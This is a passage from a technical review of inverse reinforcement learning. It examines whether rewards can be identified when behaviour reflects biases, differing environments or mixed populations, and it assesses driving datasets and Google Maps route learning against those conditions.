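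In a published comment, Abbring and Daljord argued that the main identification claim in Fang and Wang's mammogram study has no implications for the model and that the claim's proof is incorrect and incomplete. Their criticism doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think their own results confirm that a related model of welfare benefits is identified, and possibly Fang and Wang's as well. But the mammogram study doesn't prove that ordinary records reveal present bias.

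In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi had better data. They studied insecticide-treated bed nets in rural India, combining a field intervention with data they had collected specifically to study time preferences. They estimated that more than half the population was time-inconsistent, and that the sophisticated people in this group were considerably more present-biased than the naive ones. Their identification proof, as Abbring and colleagues explain, covers a model with three periods and a particular set of exclusion restrictions. The study suggests that researchers can measure present bias and naivety if they plan for it, but records of driving or robot control seldom include comparable data on time preferences.

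Researchers can sometimes avoid assuming a particular discount curve. Abbring and colleagues cite work by Daljord and others that identifies a discount function of any shape in problems where one action ends the task. That result still requires people to apply the same discount function every time they make a choice.

### Separating rewards from mistakes

Present bias is one of many ways people can fail to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) asked whether behaviour alone could reveal both a person's reward and their mistakes. Their "planner" is the behavioural model, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and any reward can explain it if the planner is strange enough.

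Three extreme explanations fit anyone's behavior. The person may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. They may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what they like least, and want the opposite of what they do. Or they may want nothing and act as they do regardless of reward. Under the first explanation, the naive gym member wanted to pay for a membership and then go home instead of exercising.

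Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify a person's reward. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short extra program can compute the observed policy from the simplest pair of planner and reward that produces it, then build any of the three extreme explanations from that policy. The extra program has the same length whoever the person is, so the extreme explanations are never much more complex than the simplest one. They argue that the explanation we would call reasonable is probably more complex than the extreme ones, because it must also specify which actions were mistakes.

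The three explanations would fit just as well if the person were recorded in more environments, because an observer can describe the environment as part of the state. The observer can, however, use varied environments to test a planner they have already chosen. If no single reward fits all the records under exponential discounting, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't show whether people discount differently or want different things.

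The argument is strongest against methods that allow any planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2015) allows only a few kinds. Its method allows that people may discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight, and may have false beliefs, and it infers their preferences, biases and beliefs together. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, the method can infer that they planned to eat at the café and gave in to temptation. Someone who takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop may have the same preferences and more foresight. The method can draw these conclusions because Evans and colleagues specified in advance which mistakes people might make.

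Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the mistakes instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans across many tasks. To start, the method needs either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the person is close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

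In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases. When they treated a biased person as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess made without any data. But when they modelled the bias correctly, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational person would have.

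In the gym example, suppose an observer knows the rewards for joining, exercising and going home, but not the size of the later benefit. If a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 joins, the benefit must be above 27, or the plan wouldn't have looked worthwhile. If they then go home, it must be below 32. If an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 joins and exercises, the observer learns only that the benefit is above 19. The narrower range depends on knowing that the person is naive and that k is 1. If the observer wrongly assumed that k was 0.5, they would infer from the same two choices that the benefit was between about 23.3 and 24, which excludes the true value of 30.

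## Whether varied behaviour reflects varied environments or varied values

An observer who combines records from different places must assume that the people in those places share a reward, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount and choose. Suppose drivers in one city leave longer gaps between cars than drivers in another. If they do so because their roads are wetter, the difference helps identify a reward that both groups share. But if they are more cautious people, the two groups have no shared reward, and an observer who assumes one will get a wrong answer.

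### The same values in different circumstances

The best-known defence of assuming shared values is the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker's essay *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title means "there is no disputing about tastes". Readers usually take this to mean that an economist who traces a difference in behaviour to a difference in tastes has nothing left to explain. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as saying that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people".

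In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what they value for its own sake, such as health or the enjoyment of music. People share these underlying wants but differ in the money and time it takes to satisfy them. Someone who has heard a lot of classical music gets more enjoyment from another hour of it than a newcomer does, so they listen more, although both value enjoyment equally. Stigler and Becker would therefore look for differences in prices, incomes and experience before concluding that two groups want different things.

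In IRL, past listening belongs in the state, so the reward can be the same function for everyone even though two people with different histories get different amounts of reward from the same concert. This makes a shared reward more plausible, but only if the observer has recorded the relevant history. Footage from a roadside camera, for example, doesn't show how long each driver has held a licence.

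If an observer added each person's identity to the state, all people would share a reward by definition, and the idea of a shared reward would become empty. Nobody's actions can turn them into someone else, so one person's demonstrations would provide no evidence about the part of the reward that applies to another. Pooling different people's demonstrations helps only if people who match on everything the observer has measured also have the same reward.

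### Different beliefs and chosen environments

People can also behave differently because they believe different things. Rosenberg (2009) points out in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that tastes determine choices only together with expectations. The reward formula contains the transition law, so it is correct only if people act on the same law the observer uses. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong.

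Suppose the person with the uneven reward in the two-room example moves from the reliable door to the one that fails 20 per cent of the time. If they knew about the fault, they would nearly always switch in A. If they haven't noticed it, they keep choosing at random, so the observer sees random choices in both environments and infers a constant reward. The equations have an exact solution, so the observer has no sign of the mistake. The constant reward predicts even odds at a jammed door, but this person would almost always try the door in A once they knew about the jam.

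Researchers can infer beliefs from behaviour if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and others on professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can use the direction of players' serves to infer how players think each direction affects their chance of winning. The reward is rarely this clear in records of everyday behaviour.

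Another difficulty is that people choose where to live and work. Drivers who hate traffic may move to the country and leave the more tolerant ones in the city. Rewards would then differ between the two environments, and the most unusual environments, which would be the most useful for identification, may attract the most unusual people. An observer who also models the choice of where to live can use it to learn what people want, but driving records usually begin after that choice.

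Average behaviour can also differ between towns because they have different mixes of people, even if each type of person behaves the same way everywhere. Suppose cautious drivers brake at 90 per cent of yellow lights and hasty drivers at 30 per cent, wherever they are. Drivers will brake at 78 per cent of yellow lights in a town where 80 per cent of them are cautious, and at 42 per cent in a town where 20 per cent are. Liu and Lin call this a composition effect. In their setting, it can make a rival's policy seem to vary between markets when every type of rival acts the same way in all of them, and they conclude that such variation identifies nothing. A statistical test can show that the gap between two towns is too large to be due to chance, but not whether it comes from composition.

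### Which differences in reward an observer can detect

Rolland and colleagues assume a shared reward without testing for it. Their equations imply the following test, which is not in their paper.

Let C be the matrix from the rank condition, v the list of both groups' values, and b the list of observed differences λ log π² − λ log π¹. If the groups share a reward, then Cv = b. Now suppose the second group's reward is r + d, where d lists the difference for each state and action. Repeating the subtraction gives

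b = Cv + d.

The observer doesn't know about d and looks for values that solve the original equations. A solution exists exactly when d = Cw for some list w, that is, when d lies in the column space of C. In that case, the observer finds v + w instead of v. The resulting reward differs from the first group's by a shaping term for the first environment, and from the second group's by one for the second environment. It explains both records perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

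The matrix has |S||A| rows and, if the rank condition holds, a rank of 2|S| − 1. The number of independent restrictions that an observer can test is therefore

|S||A| − (2|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1.

The earlier example with 18 states and 5 actions has 55 restrictions, and the groups' rewards can differ in 35 independent ways without violating any of them. One of those 35 ways is to differ by the harmless constant. With only two actions, there is one restriction regardless of the number of states.

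If the two environments are identical, the rank is only |S|, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) restrictions that together require the groups to behave identically. Varied environments therefore make it easier to identify a shared reward but harder to check that people share one. A third group in a third environment makes checking easier, because it adds |S||A| equations and only |S| unknowns. In the two rooms, a suitable third environment would raise the number of restrictions from one to three.

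With two groups in the two rooms, the only restriction is the one checked earlier, that the log-odds of switching in A and in B add up to the same sum in both environments. Suppose the first group has a reward of zero and uses the reliable door, so its sum is zero. The second group uses the door that fails 20 per cent of the time.

If the second group gets an extra reward of 0.5 for switching in either room, they switch about 62 per cent of the time in both. Their log-odds of switching in the two rooms sum to 1, so no shared reward fits. About 70 choices per room in each environment would be enough to detect this at two standard errors.

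If the second group instead gets an extra 1 for being in A, whatever they do there, they switch 37 per cent of the time in A and 63 per cent in B. Their log-odds are −0.54 and 0.54, which sum to zero, so the records pass the test. The equations then give this reward, up to a constant:

| Room | Action | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Inferred "shared" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
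| A | stay | 0 | 1 | −0.15 |
| A | switch | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | switch | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |

According to the inferred reward, people dislike switching in room A and like it in room B, which is true of neither group. It predicts that people will try a jammed door 21 per cent of the time in A and 79 per cent in B, but both groups would try it half the time in either room, because the two actions give them the same reward and lead to the same place.

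An observer who can compare more actions can usually detect a difference in how much people like a state. With three or more actions whose effects vary enough, the observer misses such a difference only if it is the same for every state. Other differences, which combine tastes for states with tastes for actions, still go undetected.

Stronger assumptions about the reward also help. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room, each group's record identifies that group's reward up to a constant, and comparing the two rewards shows that the second group likes A more. But an observer who can identify each group's reward separately has little need to pool the two groups' records.

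### Different people in the same group

Pooling can fail even when two groups contain the same mix of people. Suppose half the people in each environment have the constant reward and half have the uneven one, and the observer records everyone equally often in each room. Everyone chooses at random when the door is reliable, but when it is unreliable, the group as a whole switches 74 per cent of the time in A and 26 per cent in B.

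These figures pass the test, and the equations give a single reward, which predicts that people in A will try a jammed door 93 per cent of the time. The true figure is 75 per cent, because half the people would almost always try it and the other half would do so half the time. Liu and Lin explain that choices depend nonlinearly on rewards, so a mixture of several types' behaviour generally doesn't match the behaviour of any single type. Assigning people to the two environments at random wouldn't prevent this error, because the groups in the example are already alike.

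One remedy is to infer a separate reward for each person, but a short record may contain too little information. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) links the separate rewards through a shared prior, a probability distribution that describes how similar the rewards are likely to be. The method covers one expert doing several tasks and several experts doing the same task differently. The estimate for a person with a short record then draws partly on other people's records, to a degree that depends on the researcher's assumptions about how closely the tasks or people are related. The observer still needs to know, or learn from the records, how each person's environment responds to their actions.

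Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort the records into groups instead. Their example is a driver who is going safely to the shops one day and rushing to a meeting the next, with no label on either trip. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with a random reward for each. It then repeats two steps:

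1. For each trip, calculate the probability that it belongs to each group, given the groups' current rewards and sizes.
2. Re-estimate each group's reward and size from all the trips, giving each trip a weight equal to its probability of belonging to that group.

In the yellow-light example, suppose half of all drivers are cautious. A driver who brakes at three yellow lights in a row is then 27 times as likely to be cautious as hasty, since (0.9/0.3)³ = 27. The driver's record therefore gets a weight of 96 per cent when the method estimates the cautious group's reward. To imitate a new driver, the method averages the groups' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the driver belongs to that group, and plans with the average.

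The method assumes that all trips take place in the same environment, with one transition law and one discount factor, so it attributes every lasting difference in behaviour to a difference in reward. If two people had the uneven reward but used different doors, it would tend to put them in different groups, one seemingly indifferent and the other seemingly fond of switching in A. But it could not separate people with the constant reward from people with the uneven one if they all used the reliable door.

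The method also has to choose among the rewards that could explain each group's behaviour. In one demonstration, a walker crosses a small grid by a shortest route that avoids the puddles. The method infers that the walker dislikes puddles, because such a dislike would make the observed route more likely than other routes of the same length. This inference is reasonable, but the walker could have taken a dry route by chance.

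Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation, describes a version by Choi and Kim that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and an application by Yang and others that found different types of learner among students using tutoring software. The grouping method had worked only with discrete states and a few features. The dissertation adapts it to continuous data, for use with the hundreds of measurements common in tutoring and healthcare. More measurements can also help researchers avoid mistaking a difference in circumstances for a difference in values, if the relevant circumstances are among those measured.

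Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, examined these questions in three practical problems: highway driving, the behaviour of Twitter users, and water releases from Lake Como in Italy. They infer rewards from a fixed set of records, without first estimating a transition law or collecting new data. This is useful when nobody can write down how the environment works, as with a social network. But if the records in one group came from several environments, the observed transitions would follow different laws, and the method would need some other way to tell them apart.

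Another approach, used in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), is to assume that everyone faces the same hard constraints but has their own preferences, and to infer both from unlabelled records. This suits a warehouse where some aisles are closed to everyone and workers differ in how much they value speed. But if nobody enters an aisle, it could be closed or everyone could dislike it, and only a new environment would show which.

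Other researchers assume that people have the same goal and differ only in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviours that are the same for everyone, in proportions that depend on the demonstrator's expertise. This assumption is sensible when the task has a clear standard of success. Otherwise, the method may treat an unusual preference as incompetence. If most people who clear a table put speed first, someone who works slowly to protect the glasses would look like a poor demonstrator.

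### Separating types in economics

Economists use similar mixtures but have studied more closely when the types can be identified from the records. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu did this for dynamic discrete choice in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2009). In a simple case, all types face the same transition law. Three periods of data on each person are then enough to identify each type's share of the population and how it behaves, if the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond differently enough to changes in them.

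In the yellow-light example, an observer who sees each driver at only one light can't tell whether a town where drivers brake 60 per cent of the time contains equal numbers of cautious and hasty drivers, or only drivers who each brake 60 per cent of the time. Over two lights, 45 per cent of drivers in the mixed town would brake at both, compared with 36 per cent in the uniform town. Longer records of the same people can therefore reveal a mixture that records of single choices can't.

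Kasahara and Shimotsu's result gives each type's behaviour, but the observer must still work out each type's reward. Liu and Lin show that, once the types are separated, each type's reward has to be identified from that type's records alone. A type that makes up a tenth of the population supplies only a tenth of the data. If its environments are also half as varied as another type's, their rule for effects that involve one rival implies that it needs four times as much data as that other type. A dataset can therefore look large and varied overall but contain too little about some of the people in it.

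### Observing people whose circumstances change

The most direct way to separate values from circumstances is to observe the same people in more than one environment. Suppose the observer also recorded the second group from the table, who like being in A, using the reliable door. They would switch 29 per cent of the time in A and 71 per cent in B, while the first group switches half the time in both. Both groups have the same door, so if both know how it works, the difference must come from what they want. If the members of each group share the same reward, the observer can then identify it from that group's pair of records.

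This design assumes that people's rewards don't change between recordings. The observer can check this by restoring the old circumstances. If the old behaviour returns, a lasting change in values probably didn't cause the difference. If it doesn't, people may have formed a habit, learned something or changed what they want, and the observer needs other evidence to tell which.

Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tested Stigler and Becker's framework by combining repeated measurement with random assignment. They randomly gave some people new opportunities and looked for effects on attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. Random assignment meant that people did not select themselves into the new opportunities. The study also measured preferences separately from the behaviour those opportunities affected, which avoids inferring values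 from a choice whose consequences have just changed.

The same comparison occurs naturally when people migrate. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) used migration in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* to study why the most popular brands of everyday goods differ across the United States. They combined the purchases of about 38,000 households with information about where people had lived. Newcomers would buy what locals buy if prices, advertising and availability explained the regional differences, but would keep buying what was popular where they came from if the differences came from the shoppers themselves.

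Both explanations mattered. About 60 per cent of the gap between the old state's purchases and the new state's closed as soon as people moved. The other 40 per cent closed slowly, and half of it remained after 20 years. An observer who pooled shoppers from two states and assumed they differed only in their circumstances would therefore be wrong about a substantial part of the difference in what they bought.

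The slow part need not reflect a difference in underlying values. Stigler and Becker could attribute it to migrants' past experience, which loses influence as they gain new experience. On that view, the shoppers could still share a reward, but the observer would have to include each person's purchase history in the state. A similar study of driving would be less convincing than this one of groceries, because some people choose where to live based on the roads, while few choose based on the coffee brands sold there.

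A sudden policy change gives people less time to move to places that suit them. An observer can compare the same drivers before and after a new speed limit, and use drivers elsewhere to account for other changes over the same period. The group of drivers changes least in the first weeks, but that is also when they are most likely to have outdated beliefs about enforcement or traffic.

Researchers can test the role of beliefs by changing what people know and leaving their circumstances alone. Robert Jensen (2010) did this in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*. He found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic thought secondary school would raise their earnings very little, although the measured gain was large. He then gave students at randomly selected schools the measured figures, and over the next four years they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years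 of schooling on average than students who were not given them. An observer who assumed the boys already knew the true gain would have wrongly attributed part of their low schooling to a dislike of school.

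## Human driving data from different regions

Driving looks like a promising source of the varied data that the theorems require. Roads, rules and other drivers differ from place to place, while cars respond to their pedals in much the same way everywhere and most drivers want to arrive quickly and safely. Researchers have published thousands of hours of recordings from several continents. But most of these researchers wanted to train or test self-driving cars, so they collected many short scenes rather than long records of the same people.

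### What the recordings contain

Some teams film a stretch of road from above. In *INTERACTION Dataset*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) used drones and traffic cameras to film roundabouts, intersections and merges in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. Nearly three-quarters of the footage comes from the United States. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) flew drones beside motorways near Cologne and recorded 110,000 vehicles. Members of the same group later filmed German intersections and roundabouts. Nobody can identify a driver from that height, which Krajewski and colleagues count as an advantage for privacy, but this is a drawback for IRL because someone who passes twice looks like two different people.

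Other teams record traffic from cars fitted with sensors. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) released 574 hours of data from the fleet of the robotaxi company Waymo. Argo AI's Argoverse 2 dataset has 250,000 11-second scenes from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

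The nuPlan dataset is unusual because people drove the recording car throughout. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how hired operators, instructed to drive naturally and safely, drove one model of minivan along set routes, such as between the hotels and casinos of Las Vegas. Most other fleets mix human and automated driving, so researchers studying human drivers have to use the surrounding cars. In the Waymo data, a vehicle stays in view for seven seconds on average.

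Newer collections cover more countries. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026) reports that the company's own collection has 1,727 hours from 25 countries. When NVIDIA announced the data, it promised 20-second clips from more than 1,000 cities. If the finished collection covers that many, it averages less than two hours per city, which is very little for estimating how drivers in each city behave. *CROWD* (2026) offers continuous dashcam footage of city driving from around the world, but researchers would have to infer speed and braking from the video.

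| Dataset | Hours | Places | Length of a typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 16.5 | Four countries | About 20 seconds per vehicle |
| highD | 16.5 | Six motorway sites near Cologne | About 14 seconds per vehicle |
| Waymo | 574 | Six US cities | 20-second clips |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 | Six US cities | 11-second clips |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Drives along set routes |
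| NVIDIA | 1,727 | 25 countries | 20-second clips |

Two older studies followed individual drivers. Krajewski and colleagues describe euroFOT, a European project in which about 1,200 drivers covered more than 35 million kilometres, an average of about 29,000 each. In the American study SHRP 2, 3,150 volunteers recorded their own driving between 2010 and 2012. Records this long could help separate a driver's values from their circumstances, because they could show the same person on motorways and in towns, in rain and in sunshine. Neither dataset is freely available.

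Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes a public dataset that labels drivers by experience. It compares instructors who have taught for more than 10,000 hours with learners who have driven for 10 to 50 hours, on the same set of driving tasks. The comparison is useful for studying skill, but both groups face the same kinds of road, and a learner may be following instructions from the instructor in the next seat.

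### How selection and smoothing distort the record

IRL relies on how often drivers choose each action, and teams preparing data for self-driving cars can distort these frequencies when they select which moments to keep. Ettinger and colleagues built their dataset by searching a much larger collection for clips of merges, lane changes, turns and sharp accelerations. Suppose drivers change lanes in 2 per cent of the moments when they could, and a team keeps every lane change but only a tenth of the other moments. Lane changes then make up 17 per cent of the record. This raises the log-odds of a lane change by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so lane changes look far more attractive to drivers than they are. An observer could correct for this if the team published the chance of keeping each kind of moment.

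Waymo's software also estimates a vehicle's position at each moment from both earlier and later frames, which smooths out sudden movements. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the robotaxis in Waymo's data with robotaxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix. The Waymo data contained too few short following distances and too little abrupt braking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer driving software or different roads may explain some of the gap. They studied robotaxis, but Waymo's software smoothed the movements of human-driven cars in the same way. If a record includes only half of the actual hard stops, an observer will underestimate the value of stopping hard by about 0.69 times the noise level λ.

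### What differs from one region to another

Road layout, traffic rules and the behaviour of other drivers all change what a driver's actions lead to. When a driver signals, the car behind may slow down in one city and close the gap in another. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, local customs about who turns left first in Pittsburgh, and crowded pick-up points at Las Vegas casinos. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of 5,053 questions that tests whether AI models understand traffic in six countries, gives a rough idea of what stands out in each. The questions about India are mostly about pedestrians and overtaking, while those about Japan are mostly about road signs.

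Obvious differences in driving between regions may reveal little about rewards. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner, a program that chooses a car's path, only on data from Las Vegas, then scored how closely it matched human driving in each city. The scores were 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston, 0.41 in Pittsburgh and 0.28 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. But if positions are measured from the kerb instead of from the left or right, changing sides mirrors the road without changing the transition law. The planner's low score in Singapore therefore comes partly from a difference that cannot help to identify a reward.

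*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested models of other drivers that adapt to each nuPlan city. Planners that predicted how other cars would react scored up to 1.74 per cent higher than a baseline. This is weak evidence about how much drivers differ between cities, because nuPlan's simulator uses the same formula to move the other cars in every city.

Cars hardly vary between regions, which limits what driving data can reveal about drivers' rewards, however many regions the data cover. Suppose pressing a pedal changes a car's speed by the same amount in every city. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 1 unit of reward at every step for each metre per second of speed, and loses 9 units for each metre per second they gain. Speeding up by 1 metre per second loses the driver 9 units now and brings 1 unit at every later step, which is also worth 9 after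 discounting. Slowing down has the opposite effects, which also cancel. In every city, this driver therefore behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about speed or acceleration.

The two drivers' rewards differ by a shaping term with a potential of 10 times the speed. This term is the same in every city where the pedals work the same way, so adding cities can't remove it unless their drivers also differ in patience. The firm's capital caused the same problem in Rolland and colleagues' investment model.

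Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a combination of particular features. Karnchanachari and colleagues cite several IRL studies of driving that used hand-made features. Suppose the features are squared acceleration and the squared distance from a preferred speed. No combination of these is a shaping term that depends on speed, because any such term would also contain the product of speed and acceleration. The accuracy of the inferred reward then depends on how well the features were chosen.

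Data from wet roads would help without such an assumption, because the same brake pressure slows a car less when the road is wet. Drivers can't influence the weather, but rain changes the effect of their actions. Krajewski and colleagues filmed only on sunny, windless days, and Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night driving. These choices made the measurements more accurate but removed one of the few ways the physics of driving varies.

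### The same merge in two countries

It isn't always clear whether a difference between countries is part of the environment or part of the reward. This depends partly on how the observer writes the model.

A driver at the end of a slip road can take a short gap now or wait for a long one. Waiting costs w. If the driver takes the short gap, the car behind makes room with probability q. Otherwise there is a near miss, which costs m. With a noise level of 1, the log-odds of taking the short gap are

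w − (1 − q)m.

Suppose w is 1 and m is 4 for everyone, but the car behind makes room 90 per cent of the time in country A and 50 per cent in country B. Drivers then take the short gap 65 per cent of the time in A and 27 per cent in B.

An observer who treats the near miss as a possible outcome includes q in the transition law. The data from the two countries then give the equations w − 0.1m = 0.6 and w − 0.5m = −1, whose only solution is the true one, w = 1 and m = 4. Neither country's data would be enough alone. For example, the data from A also fit drivers who don't mind near misses and lose 0.6 by waiting.

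Another observer might ignore what happens after the driver pulls out and assign a reward directly to taking a short gap. Relative to waiting, that reward is 0.6 in A and −1 in B, so drivers in B seem more timid or more polite. This model fits each country's record just as well, but the two countries no longer have the same reward.

The same choice arises with fines. If the observer treats a fine for cutting in as a possible outcome, drivers in two countries with different policing can have the same reward, which includes a dislike of losing money. If the observer instead subtracts the expected fine from the reward for cutting in, the two countries' rewards differ. Courtesy is harder to classify. Drivers who hold back because others would honk are responding to their environment, but drivers who would hold back even if nobody honked have a different reward from drivers who wouldn't.

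Records from two merges can't show which kind of courtesy explains the difference, because the observer needs both to solve for the two unknowns and has no data left to test the answer. If w were 2 and m were 6 in B, drivers there would still take the short gap 27 per cent of the time, and the observer would still conclude that w was 1 and m was 4 in both countries. Data from a second merge in B, where cars make room 70 per cent of the time, would reveal the mistake. The observer would predict that drivers there take 45 per cent of short gaps, but they would take 55 per cent.

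The INTERACTION data come close to this design. They include a German merge and a Chinese merge where drivers from two lanes are supposed to take turns. Zhan and colleagues report similar speeds at both merges in heavy traffic, although one is on a city street and the other at a motorway entrance. The cameras film every car, so an observer could count how often the car behind makes room. But drivers probably take a short gap mainly when the car behind already seems to be slowing, so a count based only on the gaps they took would overstate how often other drivers make room.

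The amount of data may also be a problem. Zhan and colleagues recorded 574 vehicles at the German merge and 10,359 at the Chinese one. Suppose 200 of the German drivers and 2,000 of the Chinese drivers faced a choice like the one in the example, and the observer knew exactly how often cars made room at each merge. If cars made room 90 and 50 per cent of the time, the standard error of m would be about 0.4. If they made room 90 and 86 per cent of the time, it would be about 4, which is as large as m itself.

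The dataset also has three roundabouts with the same give-way rule, one each in the United States, Germany and China. They could provide a check that two merges can't, but the Chinese recording has only 227 vehicles. Zhan and colleagues chose several countries because they expected drivers' preferences and tolerance of risk to differ between them. If they do differ, an observer who pools these recordings should not assume that all the drivers share the same reward.

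### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) studied 110 million trips in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, treating each road segment as a state and each turn as an action. Almost all of their reward's 360 million parameters belong to individual road segments.

The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in the share of recommended routes that match the driver's whole route. For cars worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 per cent, under a hand-tuned mix of travel times and penalties, to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of test cities. The team took training and test trips from different dates in the same two weeks, so the result shows that the reward predicts new trips on roads it already covers.

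Other rewards would have predicted these trips equally well. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for every road out of a suburb and subtract 5 from the reward for every road into it. A route through the suburb loses 5 on the way in and gains 5 on the way out, and these cancel because the study doesn't discount later parts of a trip. Routes that start in the suburb and end elsewhere all gain 5, and routes that start elsewhere and end in the suburb all lose 5. Drivers would still choose the same route between any two places, so no number of trips could distinguish the old reward from the new one. This ambiguity is common to all destinations, even though each gives a slightly different decision problem, as Barnes and colleagues point out.

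The two rewards would lead to different predictions for a new road into the suburb. If a planner uses the altered reward and gives the new road the same value as a similar road elsewhere, the new road will look 5 units better than the existing roads into the suburb. If the original reward was the true one, the planner will overestimate traffic on the new road.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same routes. They require rewards to be zero or negative and penalise large values for individual segments. These constraints narrow the choice of rewards, but they are assumptions rather than evidence from drivers' behaviour.

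The rewards for individual segments also compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road, so the model gave that segment a large positive adjustment to cancel the penalty for private roads. This improved the recommendations, but anyone who read the adjustment as a preference would think drivers especially liked that road.

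More than half of the improvement in the test cities depends on the values of individual streets. A model with about 3,900 parameters raised the share of correct routes from 42.7 to 45.5 per cent, and the full model reached 50.3 per cent. The value of a street in Nottingham does not help predict routes in Cairo, another test city.

Barnes and colleagues also fitted a separate reward to each region and used it to predict routes in other regions. Each reward was less accurate outside its own region, and they concluded that drivers have local preferences. This test is closer to the purpose of identification than the headline result, because it applies an inferred reward in a new environment. But even if drivers everywhere wanted the same things, accuracy could fall because a reward contains corrections for local map errors, or because many rewards explain each region's routes and fitting may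 have produced a different one in each.

A more informative test would fit one reward to data from several regions and use it to predict routes in a region left out. Barnes and colleagues mention adding parameters that all regions share, but they expect little benefit because each region already has plenty of data. That is a good reason to omit them if the goal is accurate recommendations, but identifying the reward requires the regions to share one.

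The trips also come from people who were using Google's navigation at the time. Some were presumably following its suggestions, so their routes may partly reflect earlier recommendations. Google removed users' identities, so an outside observer can't compare one person's choices in two cities. Companies that dispatch drivers could make that comparison because they know who made each trip. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) cites studies that used IRL for food-delivery routes and for personalised ride-hailing routes.

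### How driving data meet the five conditions

1. Shared reward: unproven. The nuPlan operators are the best candidates because they had the same employer and the same instructions. But their reward may include keeping the job, so it may not be the reward of people driving for themselves. In most other public datasets, the observer can't follow drivers from one place to another to see whether their values stay the same.

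2. Shared states and actions, or shared features: largely met. Positions, speeds and distances mean the same thing in every country once the observer allows for the side of the road. Rewards attached to particular streets don't meet this condition.

3. Known and sufficiently different environments or discount factors: not met if the reward can take any form, because cars work the same way everywhere and drivers can't influence the weather or distant traffic. A short list of features might be enough, since other drivers' behaviour does affect what a merge or a turn leads to. The papers on INTERACTION, nuPlan and Google Maps don't calculate a rank or a singular value, so they don't show whether the differences between their regions are large enough. The airline data looked varied too, until Liu and Lin measured how little they revealed. Nor do these papers measure how patient drivers are.

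4. Adequate coverage: met for ordinary driving in daylight and good weather, but not for emergencies, night driving or heavy rain. INTERACTION does include near-collisions and one slight collision, but from only a few sites.

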